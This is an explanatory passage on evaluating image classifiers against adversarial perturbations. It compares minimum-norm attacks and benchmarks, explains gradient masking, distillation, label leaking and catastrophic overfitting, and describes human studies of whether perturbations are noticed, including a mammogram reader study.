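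On the two-variable function, with the published settings but without rounding, DDN's first step goes in the same wrong direction as DeepFool's. The second step turns upwards and lands at (0.89, 0.65), well inside the region of the wrong label. From there ε shrinks by 5% a step while the direction keeps adjusting. After 14 steps the perturbation has a size of 0.60. It then moves back and forth across the boundary as its size approaches 0.57. A decrease followed by an increase multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful perturbations shrink by 0.25% each cycle.

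Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. Sizes are on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Gradients per image | Time for all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100 steps | 100% | 0.986 | 0.959 | 48 | 5 minutes |
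| DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 1.6 hours |

Ten times as many steps reduced DDN's average by only about 6%. Carlini and Wagner's attack did better on MNIST, where its average was 1.396 against DDN's 1.456 after 100 steps, but it took 54,007 gradients per image to get there. (DeepFool's lower median on ImageNet isn't quite what it seems, for reasons to do with rounding.)

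DDN works only for L2. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, built on the same idea, also handles L∞ and two measures that favour changing few pixels. It differs from DDN in several ways:

- It shrinks a perturbation that exceeds ε but doesn't stretch one that falls short.
- It uses the margin as its loss.
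- Until it first changes the label, it sets ε from a straight-line estimate of the remaining distance, as DeepFool does. A tester doesn't have to guess a starting value.
- The percentage by which ε changes shrinks during the run, which damps the swings around the boundary.

FMN converges quickly, which makes it useful for a first look at a large set of images. On the seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Pintor and colleagues attacked with L∞ perturbations, it took 5 to 34 forward passes on average to get within 10% of the perturbation size it reached after 1,000 passes. For L2 and L∞, though, its final perturbations were about as small as those of the best older attacks, and on two hardened MNIST networks an older L∞ attack found slightly smaller ones.

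A tester still has to choose settings for FMN, such as the initial step size. On one hardened CIFAR-10 network, the median L∞ size was 0.032 when Pintor and colleagues picked the best settings for each image and 0.034 when they used the same settings for every image, or about 8.2 and 8.7 levels. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) automates the choice. It tries various losses, optimisers and step-size schedules, fits a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation size from the settings, and uses that model to decide what to try next. It found smaller perturbations on 12 hardened networks, but a tester has to repeat the search for every new network.

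### Comparing the attacks at equal cost

Papers that introduce an attack usually show it beating others, using networks, settings and numbers of steps that the authors chose. *AttackBench* compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows about 1,000 ordinary steps. It turned fixed-budget attacks into searches for the smallest perturbation by trying different values of ε for each image, and counted these trials towards the limit.

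Nobody knows the true smallest perturbations, so the benchmark uses the smallest one that any attack found for each image. An attack that matches all of these perturbations scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within their range scores zero. On the five images from the previous section, with distances from 0.85 to 7.96 levels, an attack whose perturbations were all twice as large as necessary would score 61%.

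The CIFAR-10 scores below are averages over one undefended and four defended networks:

| Attack | L2 score | L∞ score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD, several target labels | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| APGD, untargeted | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| DDN | 92.9% | – |
| FMN | 90.8% | – |
| Basic iterative method | – | 94.6% |
| FGSM or its L2 version | 37.9% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | 40.6% | 46.8% |

The basic iterative method dates from 2016, but with a search over ε it still came third for L∞. APGD is also a fixed-budget attack. Searching over ε with a good iterative attack is therefore hard to beat for someone who measures perturbations in levels. On ImageNet, DDN was again the best L2 attack, and APGD was the best for L∞.

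DeepFool ranked last for L∞ here, behind FGSM, although its L∞ perturbations were two to three times smaller than FGSM's in the original DeepFool paper. This may be because that paper used one FGSM budget for all images, whereas here ε was chosen separately for each image. Most of the networks here were also defended, and DeepFool had already done badly on defended networks in tests by Rony and colleagues.

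Implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 95.9% for L2, while the original code scored 36.2%. The two use different losses by default. In another library, APGD restarted five times instead of once and used up its passes before trying the smaller budgets. A test report should therefore name the library, its version and the loss.

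No attack scored 100%, so for every attack, another did better on some images. This supports the advice of Rauber and colleagues to run many attacks and keep the best result for each image, but it doesn't settle how to divide the computation among them. Scionis and colleagues built the combinations they published in July 2026 by starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improved the average score most per added pass. They used 17 defences to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them.

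The smallest L∞ combination spends its 4,000 passes like this:

| Attack | Passes |
| --- | --- |
| FMN | 800 |
| APGD for smallest perturbations, usual loss | 700, plus 100 on restarts |
| APGD for smallest perturbations, margin-based loss | 700, plus 1,700 on restarts |

This new version of APGD adjusts ε as it runs, much as FMN does, so it needs no outer search. DDN had topped the *AttackBench* ranking, but the L2 combinations leave it out, presumably because the attacks they include already find equally small perturbations on most of the same images.

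AutoAttack is the obvious alternative. It runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of APGD with different losses; FAB, which follows the decision boundary towards the original image; and Square, which tries random changes and needs no gradients.

For L∞ at AutoAttack's own budget, the two approaches are nearly equal, with AutoAttack slightly ahead. The combinations do better for L2. At the standard budgets, the 12,000-pass combination reduced accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 test defences, and by 1.5 percentage points more on average. On one ImageNet defence, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy, the 4,000-pass combination left 16.8%, and the 12,000-pass combination left 15.5%.

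To compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. The 12,000-pass combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test defences for L2 and on 10 for L∞, though the L∞ differences were tiny. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 passes raised the average score by only 0.73 points for L2 and 0.28 for L∞, so I would use 4,000 and put the saved computation into more images, unless the result is close to a pass mark.

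### Rounding before counting a success

Saving an image as an 8-bit file can erase changes smaller than one brightness level, as the comparison of DeepFool with FGSM showed. Most attacks that search for the smallest perturbation don't account for this because they treat brightness as a continuous number.

For the linear classifier with 150,528 weights of +0.001 or −0.001 and an image with a score of 0.25, the smallest L∞ perturbation changes every value by 0.42 levels. Rounding to whole levels erases it. The image is still easy to attack, because changing 42.4% of the values by one level each lowers the score just as far. But this perturbation has an L∞ size of 1 level instead of 0.42, and an L2 size of 252 levels instead of 164. The smallest perturbation that a file can hold is therefore larger than the one the continuous attack reports, and rounding that perturbation doesn't produce it.

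Real results fall in this range. On Inception v3, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, DeepFool's median L2 size of 0.266 is a root-mean-square change of 0.13 levels per value. DDN's median of 0.319 comes from rounded images, in which each changed value moves by at least one level, so a perturbation of that size can change at most about 6,600 of the 268,203 values. Rony and colleagues describe rounding only for DDN, so DeepFool's lower median in their table may include perturbations that no 8-bit file can store.

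Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks at an L∞ size of 0.0004, a tenth of one 8-bit pixel level. Both attacks fooled each network on roughly half of the images. This is a sound comparison of the two search methods, but the result doesn't apply to 8-bit photographs, because rounding any of the altered images to whole pixel levels gives back the original.

Carlini and Wagner round after the attack. If rounding restores the correct label, they search neighbouring images with whole-level pixel values, changing one value at a time. This repair never failed in their experiments. Rony and colleagues round at every step, so DDN always checks the label of an image that a file can store. This rounding is also the reason they change ε by 5%. Starting from an L2 size of 1, 100 reductions of 5% bring ε down to about 0.006, roughly the point at which rounding leaves one pixel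 value changed by one level.

Enforcing a restriction during the attack is generally safer than enforcing it afterwards, because the attack can compensate for what it loses while it is still running. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested another restriction, a cap on the change to any single pixel value. Enforcing the cap at every step kept the success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished perturbation did. Their attacks concentrate large changes in a few places, so clipping removes much more than rounding usually would.

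Whichever method the tester uses, the final check is to save the altered image in the format the real system receives, reload it, classify it, and measure the perturbation from the reloaded file. An FGSM search over whole-level values of ε passes this check automatically because every image it tries is already a valid file.

### What an attack can't rule out

Even after this check, the size an attack returns is only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, because a smaller one that the attack never tried might also work. Mura and colleagues compare this to looking for bugs in software, where failing to find one doesn't show that there are none.

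More computation can only lower such an upper bound. Scionis and colleagues use this to save time when a buyer compares a new classifier with an established one. If the new classifier's robustness curve after 4,000 passes is already below the established one's after 12,000, further passes can't raise it, so the buyer can reject the new classifier early. I think this is a sensible way to allocate computation, but it doesn't prove that the new classifier is less robust, because the established classifier's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further.

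Only a lower bound can rule out smaller perturbations. It is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label, and people often call it a certificate. For the two-variable function we can work one out by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −r and r, and give every term of f = 1 − x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 4x₁x₂ its worst possible value. The second term lowers f by at most r, the third by at most 0.2r and the last by at most 4r². So

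f ≥ 1 − 1.2r − 4r²

and the right-hand side stays positive up to r = 0.37. No perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.37 or less can change the label. The search over ε found one that works at 0.41, so the smallest perturbation lies between the two. DeepFool's 1.24 would have left a much wider gap.

The certificate falls short of 0.41 because it combines worst cases that can't all happen together. The third term is at its worst when x₂ is −r, but when x₁ is +r, the last term is at its worst when x₂ is +r. Some certification methods for neural networks have much the same problem because they pass a range of possible values through each layer, and their bounds can get looser from layer to layer. A certificate of half a level is correct but nearly useless for an image whose best known attack needs 6 levels.

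Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that proving lower bounds was much harder than running attacks, and that all attempts so far had required approximations. In 2024, Mura and colleagues still described an exhaustive guarantee as practically infeasible because of the computation and the number of pixel values involved. Lower bounds below the exact minimum are easier to get, particularly for networks trained to make those bounds tight.

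When a system has human reviewers, the missing lower bound matters most for small perturbations. If an attack finds a perturbation of 6 levels when 2 would be enough, the reviewers see an image that is easier to catch than one a better attacker would send. A certificate of 3 levels rules this out for an image, because it proves that no perturbation of 3 levels or fewer can change the label, whatever attack is used. Without a certificate, the tester knows only that the attacks tried so far found nothing smaller.

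## Recognising a test that overstates robustness

A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, whether the tester fixes a budget or searches for the smallest perturbation. But the tester can often recognise a weak attack because it produces results that a working attack could not.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

If the earlier two-pixel classifier f = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 15 first rounds each brightness to the nearest multiple of 10, a tiny change to either pixel of the image (120, 80) has no effect, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient never moves from this image, even with a budget of 255 levels, and a tester would report perfect robustness. But raising the second pixel from 80 to 85 makes the program round it to 90, which lowers f from 25 to −15 and changes the label from cat to dog. Rounding has raised the smallest whole-level L∞ perturbation that changes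 the label only from 4 levels to 5.

Gradient masking occurs when the gradient at an input is useless to an attacker, even though a small perturbation would change the label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of design that cause it. Some defences include an operation without a usable gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs on every run. Others chain so many computations together that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

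An attacker can get around all three. With rounding, the attacker runs the program as it is but computes the gradient as if rounding did not change the image. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the example, it restores the gradient of the plain classifier. An FGSM step of 5 levels then moves the image to (115, 85), the program rounds this to (120, 90), and the label changes. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For long chains of computation, rewriting the problem in different variables can help.

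Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, leaving out those that came with proofs. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of four to 0%. One of the other two defences was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

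### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is the best-known defence that appeared robust because it masked gradients. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then raised the success rate to 100% by changing the quantity that the attack minimises.

The defence works by training two networks of the same design. The first uses a softmax that divides the scores by a constant called the temperature, typically 100. The trained first network then labels the training images with probabilities, for example 80% "seven" and 20% "one", and the second network is trained on those probabilities at the same temperature. The temperature returns to 1 when the second network is used.

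The second network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division during training, and the scores stay that large when the division stops. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the scores for each image and found that the total averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

Suppose there are only two labels and the correct one leads by 5 points. The softmax gives the wrong label a probability of 0.7%. If the lead is 500 points, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to that probability, so it is zero for every pixel and gives the attack no direction in which to change the image.

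Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the scores before the softmax, where the gradient does not vanish. They concluded that distillation added almost no protection. That is fair for MNIST, where the average L∞ perturbation for a random target rose only from 41 to 46 levels. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 3.3 to 5.9 levels, which is a real increase but far smaller than one would have expected from an attack success rate of 0.5%.

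Raising the temperature had only made the old attack fail more often. In the original tests on MNIST, that attack's success rate fell steadily from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, which also looked like strong evidence that the defence worked. With the stronger attack, Carlini and Wagner found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average size of the perturbation.

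They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They used an ordinary network to compute adversarial examples that it misclassified with high confidence, then gave them to the distilled network. When the margin of confidence was large enough, all of them fooled the distilled network. Dividing the scores by the temperature before the softmax should have repaired FGSM as well, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

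A more modern attack can have the same problem. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated the test with APGD, the iterative attack that adjusts its own step size. The distilled network kept 99% accuracy when the attack used the usual loss, but 0% when it used a loss based on the scores before the softmax.

### Label leaking

Distillation masks the gradient by design, but a network can also learn to defeat a particular attack during training. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet images altered with FGSM, the network became more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The table compares this network with one trained and tested on a different one-step attack, which targets the least likely label and never uses the true label.

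| One-step attack in training and test | Unaltered | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Aimed at the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An attack can't make a classifier 12 points better at classifying images, so the FGSM images must contain extra information. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label by a simple, predictable rule, and the network learns to recover the label from the perturbation.

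Label leaking is easy to overlook when it is small. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images in 2014, and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000. The attack caused far more errors than that, so accuracy under attack was still low enough to look plausible.

They advise computing FGSM from the predicted label because, in their experiments, the leak disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect without true labels and describes it as a natural result of this kind of training. Using the predicted label is therefore sensible but doesn't guarantee a sound test.

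The predicted label is also a poor choice for training. A network trained on images made with it was 41% accurate under FGSM at 8 levels, hardly better than the 38% for a network with no adversarial training. Training on images aimed at the least likely label, or at a random one, gave 76%.

Even that 76% is weak evidence of robustness, because it comes from a one-step test. In a longer run, Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on images aimed at the least likely label, and it was 74.5% accurate at 8 levels under the same one-step attack. When the attack took many steps towards the same label, accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. Under the basic iterative method, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one (23.5% against 26.4%).

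### Catastrophic overfitting

Sometimes a network trained on one-step attacks does become robust for a while and then loses all its robustness within a couple of passes through the training data. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the training attack had a budget of 8 levels, and the test was a 50-step PGD attack with 10 random starts and the same budget:

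| Training | Unaltered | Under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 levels | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 levels | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 levels | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 70.93% | 40.38% |
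| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Neither accuracy on unaltered images nor accuracy under FGSM reveals the collapse. The two collapsed networks are among the most accurate in the table on unaltered images, and they have learned to resist FGSM specifically.

Wong and colleagues suspect that the training images are too uniform. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel value by −8, 0 or +8 levels, so training never includes the changes in between. A 16-level step from a random start, clipped to the budget, has much the same result. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations tended to fall in that gap, with many values changed by less than 8 levels. This failure is especially bad where people check the images, because the network resists the coarse speckle of FGSM but misclassifies images with fainter perturbations.

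*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation. A random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and FGSM's straight-line approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. A result in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) seems to support this explanation. FGSM training with a step of only 4 levels did not collapse, and its perturbations of −4, 0 and +4 levels are shorter than those of 8 levels but no more varied.

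Researchers have found several remedies, none of them complete:

- A random start works at 8 levels but not at larger budgets. At 16 levels, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% accuracy under PGD, against 30.65% for a network trained with ten-step PGD. It may also only buy time. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.
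- Early stopping saves the network from just before the collapse. Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each pass, and stop when accuracy suddenly drops. As the table shows, stopping early costs about 15 points of accuracy on unaltered images.
- A few batches of PGD training when the collapse begins can reverse it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) did this without random starts, and the network ended up robust after collapsing and recovering several times.

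The best one-step methods in Pan and Yao's comparison show that by 2026 developers could avoid the collapse on standard benchmarks. But Pan was still working on how to prevent it that year, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a network trained with one-step attacks has avoided it. A short PGD test will show whether the network has collapsed.

That test should include a random start. In *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020) retested ATDA, a one-step training method whose developers had said that it also stopped iterative attacks. When trained with a lower learning rate than the original, the MNIST network was 98.03% accurate under FGSM, 19.91% under the basic iterative method and 1.23% under PGD. The two iterative attacks used the same number and size of steps, so the difference comes from PGD's random start. Presumably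 the gradient was least useful at the original image, and the random start moved the attack away from there.

### Measuring training with the wrong attack

A weak attack can also mislead people about whether a network is improving. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 Network in Network further on FGSM images, at a tenth of the usual learning rate. After each pass through the data, they estimated the average smallest perturbation separately with DeepFool and FGSM, and divided each estimate by its value for the original network.

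The FGSM measurements overstated the benefit of the training. They also missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass. A developer who relied on FGSM would have seen steady progress and might have stopped at a network that was easier to fool than the original.

One reason may be that the experiment used FGSM both to train the network and to measure its robustness, so the network could learn to resist FGSM without becoming harder to fool in other ways. The FGSM estimate also used a single ε for all images, which depends on the harder images and can stay the same while the easier ones become even easier to fool. The experiment covers only one network, and DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the smallest perturbation, but the two measurements differed in the direction of the change as well as its size.

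### Tests that fail for ordinary reasons

Many misleading results come from plain mistakes in running an attack. Pintor and colleagues retested seven defences, including distillation, whose published results other researchers had mostly shown to be wrong. They looked for the fault in each original test, repaired it, and measured accuracy again on 100 images. These are the other six:

| Defence | Original test | Main fault | After repair |
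| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-Winners Take All | 67% | Gradients too noisy to follow | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | Gradients too noisy to follow | 0% |
| Group of diverse networks | 48% | Only 10 steps | 0% |
| A detector of altered images | 77% | Steps shrank with the gradient | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Attack ignored the compression | 1% |
| Extra "rejected" label | 75% | Attack stopped early or ended in that label | 3% |

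The table covers defences chosen for their known problems, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but it does show how large their effect can be. For the group of diverse networks, the only correction the test needed was to run the attack for 100 steps instead of 10.

Some faults are in the attack software. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD functions in four widely used libraries, including Torchattacks, returned only the last image the attack reached, even if an earlier image had fooled the classifier. In the original test of the random transformations, this hid successful attacks on 33% of the images.

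*AttackBench* found that the same attack can score very differently in different libraries. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Some other implementations crashed or mixed up the label numbers. Because of the gaps between libraries, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) asks how far we can trust the tests that certify robustness. Anyone judging a test should ask for a second implementation of the main attack, or at least for evidence that the code works on an undefended network.

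### Checks to run before believing a result

Peer review doesn't reliably catch these problems. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined SABRE, a defence that processes images before classifying them, which a top security conference had accepted that year. The SABRE paper reported more errors under one-step FGSM than under 100 steps of PGD. It also reported about 93% accuracy with a budget of half the brightness range, and accuracy that high is mathematically impossible with that budget. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 a checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and GPT-4 identified the impossible accuracy.

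The cause was one line of code, which applied BPDA to a processing step that already had a good gradient and so replaced that gradient with a worse one. Without that line, and with 100 steps of PGD, accuracy on MNIST fell to 0%. The developers released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with another tiny change. On the last version, PGD had raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of every step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

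Passing a set of checks proves much less than failing one. Carlini and colleagues say their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy all of it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, which researchers had begun to treat as a conclusive test. It concerns defences that add random noise, where masked gradients can be especially hard to recognise.

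With that caution, four checks are worth running on any classifier:

- An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack with the same ε. It has the same freedom to change the image and more information about which way to go. If it does worse, it is probably stuck, its steps are too large, or the gradient is misleading it. Plotting the loss after each step helps to find out which.
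- Doubling the number of steps should hardly lower accuracy. A real attacker who can compute 100 steps can also compute 1,000, so a test that stops while accuracy is still falling measures the tester's patience. At 8 levels on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient-based attacks to settle within 100 to 1,000 steps. Pintor and colleagues check each image separately, and flag it if the last 10 steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss.
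- A very large budget should break every input. With about 128 levels, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Any image that survives an unlimited attack therefore exposes a fault in the attack. Ten images are enough for a first look, but the attack should be iterative, since FGSM can fail on some images at any ε. When Pintor and colleagues ran this check with APGD on six recently published robust networks, it flagged all six. That means a better attack might lower their accuracy, though not by how much.
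- Attacks that don't use gradients should not win. They see only the classifier's outputs, while a white-box attacker sees those and the gradients too. If random sampling or a gradient-free search fools the classifier on images where PGD failed, the gradients are probably masked. The comparison has to be made image by image, because averages can hide such cases, and it needs patience: a gradient-free attack may take more than 100,000 queries per image. It is least informative for classifiers that add randomness, which tend to defeat gradient-free attacks as well.

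## Testing whether people notice the perturbation

A sound attack gives the tester altered images and the size of each perturbation in levels. The tester then shows the images to people, and the design of that experiment can affect the result as much as the perturbation does.

### Why size is only a stand-in for visibility

People respond to contrast, the difference in light relative to the surroundings. An ordinary screen produces light roughly in proportion to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2, so near mid-grey, a change of one pixel level changes the light by about 1.7%. In good conditions people can see broad stripes that are fainter than that, so even a one-level change may be visible. Our eyes are most sensitive to patterns with roughly two to five light-and-dark pairs per degree of the visual field (one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length), and sensitivity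 drops steeply for finer patterns.

Viewing distance affects whether people notice a perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people images 15.24 cm wide from 61 cm away, so each image spanned 14.2 degrees of their view. The images were 256 pixels across, or 18 pixels per degree, so speckle that alternates from pixel to pixel would have 9 light-dark pairs per degree. From twice as far away, the same speckle would have 18 pairs per degree and be much harder to see, even though it would change the pixel values by the same amount. Eyesight is sharp only in about the central 5 degrees, so nobody can check all of an image this large at a glance.

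Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on the background. One pattern can make another harder to see, which vision researchers call masking, and the effect is strongest when the two are similar in fineness and direction. Speckle of 4 levels may disappear among feathers or gravel but stand out in a clear sky, even though its L∞ and L2 sizes are the same in both places.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) compared two copies of the same picture, one with an adversarial perturbation and one with that perturbation flipped left to right. Flipping a perturbation doesn't change its L∞ or L2 size, but people saw more distortion in the copy with the unflipped one. Presumably, flipping the perturbation moved it out of line with shapes in the picture.

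Tanay and Griffin object to L∞ because it measures only the largest change to any pixel, while what people see also depends on how many pixels change. L2 accounts for both, but it can still be badly wrong about how different two images look. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. Changing all 784 pixels of the 7 by a quarter of their range gives an L2 distance of 7, so L2 places the altered 7 further from the original than the 9 is, even though people can still read it as a 7.

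### Small perturbations that change what people see

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small Lp-norm distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. The picture that Gilmer and colleagues shifted by one pixel shows that it isn't necessary.

To show that it isn't sufficient, they ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Each participant saw 25 images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a hardened network, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well. The studies limited the perturbations by L2, by L∞, and by L0, which is the number of changed pixels. The percentages show how often people chose the correct label:

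| Limit | Images | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the 3% result, a member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. A few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another, even though the same number of scattered dots would leave it readable. For the photographs, Sharif and colleagues used an iterative attack guided by SSIM, a standard index of how similar two pictures look. They aimed for high similarity in one group and low similarity in the other.

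The perturbations of the photographs were large. An L∞ size of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, and an L2 size of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels per value. The studies therefore don't show that 4 or 8 levels are enough to change what people see, and Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might prevent it. But the studies do show that a tester can't assume an image within the budget still looks like the original.

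Replacing L∞ with SSIM wouldn't solve the problem. In one of their examples, photographs of two different animals had a higher SSIM (0.89) than one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it (0.77). They recommend studies with people in addition to any formula, because every measure they considered had flaws.

### Readable is not the same as unaltered

Sharif and colleagues asked people what an image showed, not whether it looked altered. An older study of MNIST digits shows how different those two questions can be. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) asked 349 people on Mechanical Turk whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one.

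People named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They named 90% correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%), but only 71% when it had changed more. In a further test, which limited the change to each pixel to 70% of the brightness range, they did about as well as on the unaltered digits. The paper concludes that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", but the experiment showed only that people could still read the digits.

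The perturbations were probably easy to see. The main version of the attack set an average of 32 pixels to full brightness, many of them presumably on a black background. Papernot and colleagues also noticed that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in the altered digits than in the originals, so even a simple program could have told them apart.

The tester's question should match the reviewer's job. If reviewers label every input themselves, the tester should ask participants for a label. If reviewers only look out for tampering, the tester should ask whether the image looks altered, and should count both the altered images that participants miss and the unaltered images they flag.

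### Detection rate, false alarm rate and d′

The detection rate is the share of altered images that people call altered, and the false alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that they call altered. Neither rate is enough alone. For example, someone who calls every image altered has a detection rate of 100% without distinguishing altered images from unaltered ones.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

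d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. The formula assumes that every image seems odd to the viewer to some degree. Across unaltered images, this impression follows a bell curve, and the curve for altered images has the same shape but sits d′ standard deviations higher. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. A more suspicious viewer has a lower threshold, which raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged. A d′ of 0 means the viewer can't tell the two kinds of image apart, while 84% detection with 16% false alarms gives a d′ of about 2.

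In their study of radiologists, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to insert cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. These changes made a diagnostic network misclassify 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had classified correctly before.

They then showed five breast-imaging specialists 436 mammograms, about half of which the generator had altered, and asked whether each was real. The specialists could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure". The specialists then trained on 100 sets, each with an original, its altered version and a picture of the difference. Finally, they judged 440 new images.

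| Reader | Years of experience | Altered images detected, before → after training | Real images accepted, before → after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| 5 | under 1 | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Judging by detection alone, Reader 2 improved a lot. She gave no "unsure" answers in these sessions, so her false alarm rate was 100% minus the share of real images she accepted. It rose from 35% to 51%. Her sensitivity was

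before: z(0.51) − z(0.35) = 0.025 + 0.385 = 0.41  
after: z(0.65) − z(0.51) = 0.385 − 0.025 = 0.36

The training made her more suspicious but no better at telling real images from altered ones. Much of her new suspicion was of real images that showed cancer. She accepted 64% of these as real before the training and only 31% afterwards, though each figure is based on fewer than 40 images.

Reader 3 did learn something, because after training she detected 16 percentage points more of the altered images and accepted only 3 points fewer of the real ones. Reader 5 ended up worse than chance, rejecting 27% of the altered images and about a third of the real ones. Reader 4 was by far the best, with a d′ of about 2.1 before training and 2.2 after.

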